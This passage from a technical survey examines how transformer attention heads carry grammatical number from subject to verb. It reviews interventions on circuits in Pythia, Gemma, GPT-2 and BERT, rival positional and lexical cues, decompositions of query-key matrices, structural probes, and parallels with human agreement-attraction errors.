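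The circuit deliberately leaves out L15 H2 and the neurons at the preposition, which also carry some of the signal. It also leaves out the first feed-forward block, because averaging out this block at the subject increased the loss on the verb by about 0.8, while doing the same in layer 5 made no difference. Yao and colleagues suspect that the first block creates the number signal and the circuit only transports it.

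### Number as a single quantity

The part of L13 H7's output that carries number is remarkably small. Before the output matrix, the head produces a vector x of 256 numbers. The researchers trained a direction v of length 1 so that swapping only the part of x along v would change the verb:

x_new = x + ((x_other − x) · v) v

Here x_other is the head's vector for the phrase with the opposite subject number. On the evaluation phrases, this one direction was 71% necessary and 71% sufficient, slightly more than the whole output. Intervening on the other 255 dimensions slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct verb. By this stage, the model represents grammatical number as something close to a single quantity, like the +1 and −1 in the simplified example of keys and cabinets.

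In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar signal in Gemma 2B and showed that it works across languages. They tested sentences with a relative clause after the subject, where "executive" calls for "has" and "executives" for "have". When they swapped the output of one head at a time, L13 H7, which happens to have the same label as the Pythia head, had the largest effect. The direction along which this head's outputs varied most separated singular from plural subjects in English, and the same analysis of Spanish sentences gave an equally clear separation.

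One neuron in the same layer's feed-forward block responds to this signal. It raises the probability of forms such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and favors forms such as "is" and "has" when its activation is negative.

To test whether the two languages share the signal, the researchers took the direction they had found in English and added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction in sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. In one example, the plural "eran" ("were") replaced the singular "era" ("was") among the ten most likely next words, while most of the others stayed the same.

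Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have heads that play the same role, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb's number only when the subject was plural. English and Spanish are fairly similar, and the Spanish sentences follow the English template, so the shared signal may not extend to languages with a very different structure.

Other studies cover more languages in less detail. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that next-token models share agreement neurons across languages. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi and colleagues swapped head outputs in five model families across 29 languages. Two languages whose verbs change with the subject had more similar patterns of important heads than one such language and one without agreement. The English pattern was closer to those of languages with agreement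 in the third person singular, where English verbs do change. But the prompts were conjugation exercises with an instruction, a verb and a pronoun, so models may use other heads in ordinary sentences.

### New constructions and an added adverb

Yao and colleagues selected their circuit using only phrases with a preposition. They then measured how necessary and sufficient it was on other constructions and on 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

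| Construction | Example | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The guard near the doctors" | 78 | 83 |
| Relative clause about what the subject did | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86 | 89 |
| Relative clause about what someone did to the subject | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76 | 80 |
| Nothing between subject and verb | "The guard" | 67 | 78 |
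| WikiText | "The origins of Imagism" | 73 | 82 |

The circuit also works with words that weren't used to select it. Its sufficiency was 82% for 13 new subjects and 85% for 36 new verbs. Its activations from one construction can also control the verb in another. For example, activations from relative clauses moved the gap 95 to 97% of the way in prepositional phrases.

The exceptions are phrases such as "The guard", whose activations moved the gap only 53 to 59% of the way in longer phrases. This makes sense because the subject is already the last word, so its number doesn't need to move to a later position. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports a similar division in Pythia-70M, where the circuit for agreement across a relative clause overlaps heavily with the one for prepositional phrases but less with the one for simple sentences.

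The circuit works much less well when an adverb is added before the verb. In "The guard near the doctors often", its sufficiency falls to 42%. Swapping the circuit's activations lowers the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still slightly favors the original verb form. The full model predicts the correct form after these phrases, so it must carry the subject's number to the verb partly by other means.

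Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last eight neurons may work only after a noun phrase. This doesn't fully fit their other results, because "The guard that the doctor liked" ends in a verb and the circuit has a sufficiency of 80% there. Another possible explanation is that the query at "often" matches the subject's key poorly, leaving L13 H7 with little information to pass on. Swapping the whole circuit can't distinguish between these explanations.

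### A less compact result in GPT-2

In a 2025 study of GPT-2 Small, Africa used a stricter test. He kept a few heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from randomly chosen prompts, rather than disturbing only a few heads. He started with the most influential heads and added more as long as they improved the choice of verb.

On prompts such as "Alice", which calls for "walks", 12 of the 144 heads were correct 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the whole model. But all of these prompts called for a singular verb, so a circuit that always predicted singular verbs would also have done well. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads scored 53%, little better than guessing, while the whole model scored 88%. When the prompts combined all the complications, including negation and irregular verbs, even 125 heads scored only 80%, compared with 100%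 for the whole model.

These results don't show that GPT-2 lacks a compact circuit for agreement. The search added heads one at a time, so it could miss heads that are useful only in combination, and it did not select feed-forward neurons. Africa also warns that the heads he found may attend to the first token rather than the subject. In a prompt such as "Alice", the first token is the subject, so these prompts don't distinguish between the two.

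### Why the interventions say little about the match

The heads that matter most for the verb don't always attend mainly to the subject. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Gemma's L13 H7 spreads its attention broadly but has a larger effect than L17 H4, the head that focuses on the subject noun. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, the 20 most influential heads gave the subject pronoun only 29% of their attention on average in languages with agreement.

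One reason may be that the subject's number has already moved to other words. In Gemma, swapping middle-layer activations at "that" or at the verb after it also affected the later verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found two routes in Pythia-70M. One goes straight from the subject to the last word, and the other passes through the word right after the subject. They found no routes longer than these, even when the relative clause was long. In "The keys to the cabinet", the second route would pass through "to", so the query at "cabinet" would have to match the key at "to" rather than the subject's key.

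Even when a head does attend to the subject, swapping its output reveals little about why. Write a_j and v_j for the attention weights and values in "The key to the cabinet", and a'_j and v'_j for those in "The keys to the cabinet". The change in the head's output is

r' − r = Σ_j a_j (v'_j − v_j) + Σ_j (a'_j − a_j) v'_j

The first sum comes from the values and the second from the attention weights. A swap combines the two because it replaces the whole output. If the head attends equally to "key" and "keys", the second sum is zero, and the swap tests only the effect of the difference in values. The head must give the subject some weight for that difference to reach the output, but the swap doesn't show whether the weight depends on the noun's role, its position or something else that is the same in both phrases.

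The altered phrases in the study by Yao and colleagues give a little more evidence about the match. Adding an adjective before the subject, an opening word such as "Apparently" or a longer distractor changes the subject's position or its distance from the verb. The circuit's sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88%, so the match is unlikely to depend only on a fixed position or distance. Sufficiency was also 85% for "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where a rule that always picks the first noun would pick "office" instead of the subject, "guard".

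A rule that picks the first noun outside a prepositional phrase would still work for all of these phrases and for the relative clauses in the table. It would fail on "The guard that the doctors near the pilot", where the next verb agrees with "doctors", but the tests include no such phrases.

Solinsky and Pakhomov initially expected the query at the last word and the key at the subject to share a feature that marks the subject of a verb. They trained sparse autoencoders on the queries and keys, which reconstructed the vectors very accurately but did not help them find such a feature. They suspect that queries and keys contain too little information for this method to be suitable. Their circuit diagrams instead link words through features of the values, which show what information moves between words but not how the model determines which words to attend to.

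## What makes a query match a subject's key

When an attention head attends from "cabinet" to "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet", its score depends only on the vectors at those two positions and, in most models, the distance between them. Intervening on the head's output can show that it carries the subject's number, which Pythia-1b encodes along a single direction, but can't show which property of "keys" raised the score. "Keys" is the subject of the coming verb, but it is also the first noun, a plural, a common word and the word three places back. A head that responds to any one of these properties would attend to it here.

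### Phrases that separate the rival cues

To tell a rival cue from the syntactic role, researchers need a phrase in which the two point to different words.

| Possible cue | Test phrase | Word with the cue | Subject of the next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest noun | "The keys to the cabinet" | cabinet | keys |
| First noun | "In the drawers, the key to the box" | drawers | key |
| First noun outside a prepositional phrase | "The toys that the boy near the window" | toys | boy |
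| Three words back | "The keys to the old cabinet" | to | keys |
| Plural ending | "The key to the cabinets" | cabinets | key |
| The particular word "keys" | "The box for the keys" | keys | box |
| Noun that often names a doer | "The letter from the managers" | managers | letter |
| Doer of the latest action | "The guard praised by the doctors" | doctors | guard |

No single phrase rules out every cue. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) uses "the dogs that chase the cat run" to separate the subject from the nearest noun, but "dogs" is also the first noun. "The toys that the boy near the window" is harder. The next verb agrees with "boy", although "window" is the nearest noun and "toys" is the first. "Toys" is also the only plural, so choosing the noun that differs in number from the last one would give "toys" too.

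A head could still find "boy" by choosing the nearest noun outside a prepositional phrase. That cue fails on "The toys that the boy lost", where the next verb agrees with "toys". Requiring a noun that doesn't yet have a verb fixes this, but the cue is then close to what a linguist means by the subject of the next verb.

Transformers sometimes treat the noun nearest a verb as its subject. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) examines a model that translates sentences into formulas recording who did what. Its training sentences had prepositional phrases after objects but not after subjects. In one example, two such phrases separated the doer from the verb, and the model labeled the noun closest to the verb as the doer.

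The evidence on the first noun is mixed. Africa concedes that his GPT-2 heads may simply attend to the first token or to a proper noun. He also found heads that attend to "and" in compound subjects such as "Alice and Bob". Such a head could get the subject's plural number from "and" without matching either name. In Pythia-1b, the agreement circuit still worked when Yao and colleagues put "At the office" before the subject, so it can't depend on the first noun alone.

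An appendix to *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* measures how the choice of verb changes if a head keeps its input but takes on the attention weights it would have had with a subject of the opposite number. The effects were small and possibly just noise. We would expect this if the heads attend equally to singular and plural nouns, but it doesn't show what they respond to instead. The appendix suggests that attention in the lower layers may depend mainly on the positions of important words. It also reports possible signs of more abstract structure in the upper layers, spread over many heads.

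### The subject and the doer

In the passive sentence "The guard was praised by the doctor", the guard is the subject, but the doctor is the agent (the one doing the praising). Passives are therefore the obvious test of whether attention depends on grammar or meaning.

The test is limited for next-token models because "doctor" hasn't appeared yet when the model predicts "was". No attention head can attend to it instead of the subject. The competing nouns at that point are ones that only look like doers, such as "managers" in "The letter from the managers", and ones that did something earlier, such as "doctors" in "The guard praised by the doctors". A head that attends to "letter" and "guard" in these phrases does not depend on whether a noun looks like a doer or did something earlier.

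When a model can attend to the whole sentence, passives do separate the grammatical subject from the agent. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in BERT, which can attend in both directions. The study used 50 sets of sentences in 12 structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman was given the milk by the man", along with versions in which the man and the woman trade places. The subject of "give" is the giver in seven structures, the recipient in two and the milk in three.

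For each of BERT's 144 attention heads, Denning and colleagues trained a classifier to judge from the attention weights whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient. They trained it on ten of the twelve sentence structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs. The best head, in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In most structures, this head's verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient regardless of their grammatical positions, so the head seems to track the doer of the action rather than the grammatical subject.

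Denning and colleagues designed the sentences so that no simple cue would identify the giver in every structure, but a head that combined two surface cues could still find it every time. The giver follows "by" in all five passive structures and is the nearest noun before the verb in all seven active ones. The researchers did not intervene on the head, so the head may not affect BERT's predictions.

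The same work compared whole sentences in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, another next-token model. In all four, the vector for "The lawyer saved the author" was more similar to the one for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the passive sentence, which has the same meaning as the first, to be more similar to it. These vectors therefore seem to reflect sentence structure more than meaning, although the two active sentences also contain the same words, which would make their vectors similar anyway.

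A next-token model has to predict the doer in a passive sentence, and the verb helps it do so. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads in early layers of GPT-2 in which "by" attends strongly to the verb before it. It suggests that information about the verb then moves to "the", from which the model predicts the doer. Most of the heads involved seem to attend based on position.

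Other recent work on semantic roles, such as doer, instrument and location, doesn't separate the doer from the subject. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small next-token models on Wikipedia text and froze their transformer layers. They then trained the token embeddings and a linear readout to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in the sentence. The models scored 12 to 19 points higher than models whose frozen layers had random weights, on a scale where 100 means every answer matches exactly. Next-token training must therefore teach the layers something useful for the task. But the doer is usually the subject in ordinary text, so a model that had learned only to identify subjects would also answer many of these questions.

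Griffiths and Musolesi also removed feed-forward neurons associated with doers and then fine-tuned the models. The score on questions about doers fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model but rose by 14.4 in the largest. GPT-2 and Pythia showed a similar trend as size increased. A component that responds to a role in a small model may therefore have a different function in a larger one. These results are about feed-forward neurons and are not direct evidence about queries and keys.

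Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied eight semantic roles, not including the doer, in Pythia and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared phrases such as "The courier delivered the package to the", where "office" fits, and "The courier delivered the package with the", where "truck" fits. For each role, about 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks accounted for roughly 90% of the measured influence, and these components were largely different from role to role. The results held up when the researchers reworded the prompts for two roles. But "courier" is both the subject and the doer in both example phrases, and the preposition indicates which kind of word comes next.

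### Attention to a fixed distance

A head can also find the subject by its distance from the current token, without using any property of the noun. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B that attend a fixed number of tokens back. All three models use rotary encoding. Some heads attend to the previous token, and others attend more than 500 tokens back.

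In such a head, the queries of all tokens point in almost the same direction before the rotation, and so do the keys. The reason is that the tokens' vectors share a large common component, and W_Q and W_K mostly keep that component and discard the rest. What remains to distinguish one position from another is the rotation, which gives the score the form

s_ij ≈ Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

Here θ_l is the speed at which the l-th pair of numbers rotates, in radians per token. The strength A_l and the phase φ_l are almost the same for all tokens. The score peaks at the distance where the strongest cosines reach their maximum together.

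Suppose a head has two such terms, each with strength 5, with speeds of 1 and 0.5 and phases of −3 and −1.5. Both cosines equal 1 at a distance of three, so the score there is 10. It is 7.1 at distances of two and four, and much lower at zero and one. In "The keys to the cabinet", "keys" is three positions before "cabinet", so 90% of the attention from "cabinet" goes to "keys". The head would seem to find the subject in this phrase, but its scores depend only on distance. In "The keys to the old cabinet", "to" is three positions back, so it gets 90% of the attention and "keys" gets only 5%.

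Cheng and colleagues gave real models random tokens, and the fixed-distance heads kept their attention pattern. They also proved that gradient descent produces such heads in a small attention-only model if the token vectors share a strong common component and the rotation speeds meet certain conditions.

Random tokens are a useful control for claims about syntax. If a head still attends three tokens back in a string with no grammar, grammar isn't needed to explain why it links "cabinet" and "keys". Linzen and colleagues point out that any number of words can separate a subject from its verb in real text, so no fixed distance can work for all sentences. A head could still combine a fixed distance with other cues. A single head has both fast and slow rotations, and earlier work cited by Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma-7B uses the fast ones for position and the slow ones for meaning.

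### Splitting the matrix into pairs of directions

Test sentences reveal a cue only by its effects on attention. Researchers can also look for the cue in the matrix itself. Singular value decomposition writes any query-key matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W_QK = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

The score then becomes

s_ij = (1/√d) Σ_r σ_r (u_r · x_i)(v_r · x_j)

Each term multiplies the querying position's component along u_r by the other position's component along v_r, then scales the result by the singular value σ_r. In Pythia-1b, a head has at most 256 such terms. They depend only on the product W_QK, so they stay the same if the query and key matrices are replaced by another pair with the same product. A clean subject match would appear as one term with a large σ_r, in which u_r represents "a verb is due" and v_r represents "possible subject".

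*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found the features a head uses to lie close to its singular vectors, or within a small group of them. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) applies automatic labeling to the three strongest singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. The procedure generates a description of what activates each direction and checks how well that description predicts which texts activate it. A label such as "subject nouns" would still need to be checked with the test phrases above, because most texts that contain a subject also contain a first noun.

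The decomposition also requires the vectors u_r to be at right angles to each other, and likewise the v_r, but a model's features need not be. If the direction for "possible subject" overlaps with the direction for "plural", a singular vector may mix the two. If a head has two equally strong matches, the decomposition is not unique, because many mixtures of the two are equally valid. In a model with rotary encoding, W_QK without the rotation gives the scores only at a distance of zero, and the singular vectors can differ at other distances.

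### Splitting a score into products of features

The alternative is to start from features found in the residual stream and calculate how much each pair contributes to a score. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders for this, which describe each vector as

x_j = c + Σ_n b_n f_n + e_j

where c is a constant vector, the f_n are features with strengths b_n, and e_j is whatever the features miss. The vector x_i at the querying position has the same form, with strengths a_m. Leaving out the error terms, the score is

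√d s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n f_mᵀ W_QK f_n + Σ_n b_n cᵀ W_QK f_n + (terms that don't depend on j)

The terms in parentheses add the same amount to every position's score, so the softmax cancels them. The double sum contains the matches between queries and keys. The single sum is a preference for certain words, whatever the query contains. Kamath and colleagues found such preferences in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The heads that retrieved a repeated name tended to attend to names, and those that answered multiple-choice questions tended to attend to correct answers.

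A head might give extra attention to subjects all the time, or only when a verb is due. Suppose a general preference for subjects raises the score of the subject "keys" above that of "cabinet" by 1, and a match with a query encoding "a verb is due" adds another 2. "Keys" then gets about 20 times as much attention as "cabinet" before a verb, and 2.7 times as much elsewhere. Measuring attention only before verbs would not reveal that part of the preference is always there.

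Several matches can also contribute to one score. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a passage about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended in "Aunt Mary", and the model added "Sue". At the second "Mary", features for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched each other separately. A head that finds subjects could similarly add up scores for being a noun, being at a certain distance and matching the role, and the question would then be how much each cue contributes.

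The method also allows a more precise intervention than swapping a head's output. Kamath and colleagues changed features only where the heads compute their attention scores, so the values stayed the same. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads at once to change the model's answer, and suspect that other heads compensate when fewer are changed. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. Changing a subject feature in a single head might therefore leave the verb unaffected even if the head normally uses that feature.

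No published study appears to have isolated a subject feature in this way. The examples in Kamath and colleagues' work are repeated names, opposites, multiple-choice answers and checks of whether a statement is correct. Lee and colleagues found small groups of directions in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B for categories of meaning and for tracking which items belong together. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later introduced an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, which could help researchers check a head's behavior on more than a few prompts. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for a feature marking a verb's subject in Pythia-70M's queries and keys, but their autoencoders did not reveal one. Any such feature in the keys could mark a noun only as a possible subject, because the causal mask hides the later words that determine which noun the next verb agrees with.

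### Asymmetry is not a subject-verb relation

Saponati and colleagues take a broader approach and measure the overall shape of W_QK. Any square matrix M is the sum of two parts:

M = (M + Mᵀ)/2 + (M − Mᵀ)/2

Swapping two vectors leaves their score under the symmetric part unchanged and flips the sign of their score under the antisymmetric part. The symmetry score compares the sizes of the two parts. It is positive when the symmetric part is larger and about zero for a random matrix.

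A second measure, the directionality score, compares the unusually large rows of W_QK with its unusually large columns. Each row corresponds to one component of the querying word's vector, and each column to one component of the attended word's vector. A large column means that a single component of the attended word's vector can strongly affect that word's attention score.

Saponati and colleagues derive both properties from the training updates, which add multiples of x_i x_jᵀ to W_QK. In masked training, each of two words can help predict the other, so the updates for a pair roughly mirror each other and W_QK becomes more symmetric. In next-token training, only the earlier word serves as context, and each update adds to the columns where that word's vector has large components. The researchers conclude that next-token training produces more large columns than large rows.

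Trained models fit both predictions. Models with two-sided context, such as BERT and ModernBERT, had more symmetric matrices than next-token models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, whose matrices had a few dominant columns. In 12-layer models trained from scratch, the scores for both properties started at zero, then diverged between the two types of model. Some middle layers of the next-token models developed a strong antisymmetric part.

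This asymmetry is not good evidence of grammar, even though a verb has to attend back to its subject in a next-token model. A matrix that contained only a match between "a verb is due" and "possible subject" would have a symmetry score of zero if the two directions were at right angles, the same as a random matrix. Reversing the match, so that subjects attended to verbs, wouldn't change the score. Dominant columns aren't specific to grammar either, since a head that attends to the first token from everywhere could produce one.

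The same contrast between the two kinds of training appears in vision and audio models, which have no verbs or subjects to relate. Saponati and colleagues also found that starting masked models with a symmetric W_QK lowered the final loss in five of six comparisons. Symmetry therefore seems to suit masked training in general, whatever relations the text contains.

### Retraining only the queries and keys

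If grammatical information is already present in a model's vectors, a small change to W_Q and W_K may be enough to make attention follow it. Zeng and Xiong (2022), in *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models*, tried this with BERT. They wanted to recover constituents, the groups of words that form phrases, from attention weights. Their method scores a group of words by

(average attention among words inside the group) − (average attention between inside and outside words)

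For example, if the average weight between the words in "the cabinet" is 0.30, and the average weight between them and the other words is 0.05, the group scores 0.25. The parser repeatedly splits the sentence where the two resulting groups have the highest total score.

Zeng and Xiong noticed that the query and key matrices strongly affected the results, so they froze the rest of BERT and retrained only these matrices on a few sentences with annotated trees. With 20 trees, their parser did better than an earlier method that used 50. Twenty trees are hardly enough to teach a grammar from scratch, which suggests that BERT's other weights already supplied much of what the parser needed.

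Because this training used annotated trees, it tests what queries and keys can learn from labels rather than from predicting words. Ravishankar and colleagues also improved BERT's attention about as much by updating only the values, so the improvement doesn't require changing W_Q and W_K. Finding phrases is also different from finding subjects. Grouping "The keys to the cabinet" into a phrase doesn't establish that the verb agrees with "keys" rather than "cabinet". Zeng and Xiong's score also averages attention in both directions, so it would be the same whether every word in the phrase attended to "keys" or "keys" attended to every word.

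## Whether the learned geometry amounts to grammar

A transformer whose queries match the keys of subjects doesn't necessarily have a grammar. Someone who believes that it does could argue as follows:

1. Attention links words in the way a dependency parse does.
2. The links depend on the words' syntactic roles, not on cues that usually accompany those roles.
3. The model uses the links to make its predictions.
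4. The links extend to new words, new constructions and deeper nesting.
5. Anything that does all this is a grammar.

The conclusion follows only if the first four premises are true of the same links in the same model. So far, researchers have mostly tested the premises on different links and in different models. The closest matches with parses come from BERT, the most thorough interventions from Pythia and Gemma, and some of the best evidence of generalization from the outputs of models trained on artificial text.

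### Links between words, but no tree

Evidence from BERT supports the first premise for single relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, but not for whole sentences. Even after averaging several attention heads for each relation, Limisiewicz and colleagues found the right governor for only 52% of words. In GPT-2, position alone explained the score of the attention head that matched dependencies best.

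A defender could reply that the model keeps the tree in its vectors, where later attention heads could read it. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, looked for such trees in five models with a method called a structural probe. The probe is a matrix B, trained on parsed newspaper text, that turns each word's vector x into 64 numbers so that

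‖B(x_i − x_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the parse

In the parse of "The keys open the door", "keys" is one link from "open" and two from "door". The researchers then joined the words of each sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance and counted how many of its links were in the parse. At the best layer, 78% of the links were in the parse for both next-token models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The probe can't simply have learned English grammar from the parsed sentences, because it found only 9% of the links in a model trained on text with shuffled words.

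Expanding the distance shows how this geometry relates to attention:

‖B(x_i − x_j)‖² = ‖Bx_i‖² + ‖Bx_j‖² − 2 x_iᵀ BᵀB x_j

The last term has the form of an attention score, with BᵀB in place of W_QK. A query-key matrix could therefore in principle recover much of the tree from the vectors. But Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge nobody has yet proved that the models use what the probe finds. BᵀB is also symmetric, and the probe doesn't label its links, so it treats the subject "keys" and the object "door" alike, as neighbors of "open".

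### Roles and bundles of cues

The second premise, that the links depend on roles, has the weakest support. No published study appears to have isolated a subject feature in the keys. Attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa match relations less well when the word pair is unfamiliar, and the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b might pick the first noun outside a prepositional phrase rather than identify the subject.

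Linguists identify subjects by cues such as word order, case and agreement, so an attention head's reliance on such cues doesn't show that it is only guessing at the subject. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, also points out that linguists have no agreed universal set of syntactic relations. If a combination of cues picked out the subject in every construction, it would be hard to say what the model was missing. This argument requires the cues to work in every construction, so the second premise can't be settled separately from the fourth.

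### Whether the model uses the links

Interventions show that single attention heads can carry the subject's number to the verb. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds evidence about word order from three multilingual models translating short sentences. In one example, a model translating "I saw the green car" into French has reached "J'ai vu la". The next word should be the noun "voiture", because French puts this adjective after the noun. The researchers replaced one layer's activations with those from a Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair", where the adjective comes next.

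| Layer replaced in Llama 3 8B | Predicted word | What comes from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | "voiture" (French, "car") | nothing |
| From layer 14 | "verte" (French, "green") | word order |
| From layer 17 | "groene" (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| From layer 19 | "rode" (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and meaning |

At layer 14, the model predicts an adjective where Dutch word order would place one, but the word is French. In Llama 3 and a second model, Aya Expanse, replacing the output of a single attention head raised the probability of the other word order but had little effect on the probability of the other language. In the third model, mGPT, the most sensitive head also responded to the language.

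These results support the claim that models use some grammatical information separately from vocabulary, although the effect of word order alone was generally modest. They don't show that the models match queries to subjects, since a model can choose between an adjective and a noun without finding a subject.

### New constructions

Ordinary text contains so many constructions that it is hard to know what a model has seen. Training a model on restricted text avoids this problem. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues in which every subject in the training text stood right next to its verb. The text had sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but none like "The key to the cabinets is on the table".

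In this text, the subject was always the noun just before the verb, so the models could have learned to make the verb agree with its subject or with the preceding noun. On test sentences where the two differ, the models preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are". The training sentences don't favor either rule for agreement, so the preference must come partly from how the models learn and from the other structures in the text.

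Whether a network learns a structural rule also depends on its training objective. In an earlier experiment, recurrent networks learned to turn statements into questions using a rule based on word order instead of structure. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and these models learned the structural rule.

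This is good evidence that a language model can extend agreement to a construction it has never seen. But it measures the model's choices, not its attention, so the mechanism responsible could be outside attention. When researchers isolate a mechanism, it may generalize less widely than the model's behavior. The compact circuit in Pythia-1b works for relative clauses but loses much of its influence when an adverb comes before the verb.

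### Longer distances and more varied words

A grammatical rule applies whether two words are next to each other or ten words apart. Vigneaux and colleagues found that the structural probe recovers fewer links as the distance grows. In all five models, the average fell steeply over the first few words, then stayed nearly flat. Deeper layers recovered the longer links better.

They also measured the diversity of each relation's governors, which is higher when there are many different governors, though those with similar vectors add less. Two equally common governors with unrelated vectors give a diversity of one bit, while a cosine similarity of 0.5 between them lowers it to 0.42 bits. They then used distance and diversity to predict how well the probe recovered each of 42 relations. The next table restates their results in percentage points, assuming they used natural logarithms of distance.

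| Model | Available context | Links recovered (%) | Change if all distances double | Change per extra bit of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | both sides | 81.5 | −17 | −8 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | both sides | 78.8 | −16 | −7 |
| ModernBERT | both sides | 76.2 | −15 | −6 |
| GPT-2 | earlier words | 77.6 | −15 | −8 |
| GPT-J | earlier words | 78.3 | −13 | −7 |

GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, but its vectors yield only slightly more links than those of the much smaller GPT-2.

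Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that these models identify relations partly through particular words, which limits how abstract their representation of syntax is. They suggest that an attention head links words to their governors less reliably when the governors' vectors point in many different directions. Reliance on particular words would count against the fourth premise, because a role that depends on familiar words is less likely to extend to new ones.

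The evidence is indirect, however. Relations with varied governors differ from other relations in many ways, and comparing 42 relations can't separate all these differences. The drop with distance may come partly from the method. The probe builds the shortest possible tree, so it leaves out a correct long link whenever a chain of shorter ones connects the same words. The drop also isn't universal, since in BERT the link between "think" and "needs" in sentences like "I think he needs cookies" is almost as easy to recover at long distances as at short ones. People also find distant links harder to process, but linguists don't usually conclude from this that people lack the relation.

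### Clauses inside clauses

Nesting is a different test from distance. "The key really very often is" adds words between subject and verb but no structure, while "The key that the man lost is" adds a clause with its own subject and verb. In "The key that the man that the dog bit lost is rusty", all three subjects come before any of their verbs, and the verbs follow in reverse order. The sentence is grammatical, although most readers struggle with it.

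There is little direct evidence about how current models handle sentences with nested clauses. The studies of these sentences that Futrell and Mahowald cite date from 2019 and 2020, and researchers have tested the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b only on sentences with one clause inside another.

The skeptics Murphy and colleagues gave more recent models a harder test, asking whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can be both a noun for an alien creature and a verb meaning "to please". On one reading, the sentence is about glarts that other glarts please, so the main verb has a plural subject and should be "glart", not "glarts". The model would have to nest a clause and check agreement across it, using a word it had never seen.

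Futrell and Mahowald object that even professional linguists aren't sure how to answer this question. When they put it to Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave the answer Murphy and colleagues intended. They generally advise against judging a model by single prompts, and note that a model may answer explicit questions about grammar differently from how it produces ordinary text. The answer therefore shows what the model can work out, but not whether its attention links nested subjects to their verbs.

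Every real transformer must also fail at some depth of nesting, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. This alone doesn't distinguish transformers from people, who fail on sentences nested much less deeply than linguists' rules allow.

### Errors that people make too

People sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are rusty" and often don't notice the mistake when they read it. They make this error less often when the second noun is singular, as in "The key to the cabinet are rusty". Psycholinguists call this effect agreement attraction.

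One explanation is cue-based retrieval, the theory that people search their memory for words with certain features. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (Turk and Neu, 2026) describes how it works. Readers who have seen "The key to the cabinets" expect a singular verb. If they read "are" instead, they search for a noun that is plural, has the form of a subject and stands in subject position. English nouns look the same as subjects and objects, so both "key" and "cabinets" have a suitable form.

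| Noun | Plural | Form of a subject | Subject position | Matching cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| "cabinets" | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| "cabinet" | no | yes | no | 1 |

No noun matches completely, so readers usually notice that something is wrong. But "cabinets" matches better than "cabinet", and readers occasionally retrieve it and accept the sentence.

Attention works in much the same way if the query contains the cues, the key contains the noun's features and the score adds up the matches. Suppose subject position counts three times as much as each of the other two cues. The scores are then 4 for "key", 2 for "cabinets" and 1 for "cabinet". If attention is split between only the two nouns in the sentence, "cabinets" gets 12% of it, while "cabinet" in its place would get 5%. The plural distractor interferes more even though subject position has the most weight.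 A distractor error therefore doesn't rule out a query-key match that includes the subject role.

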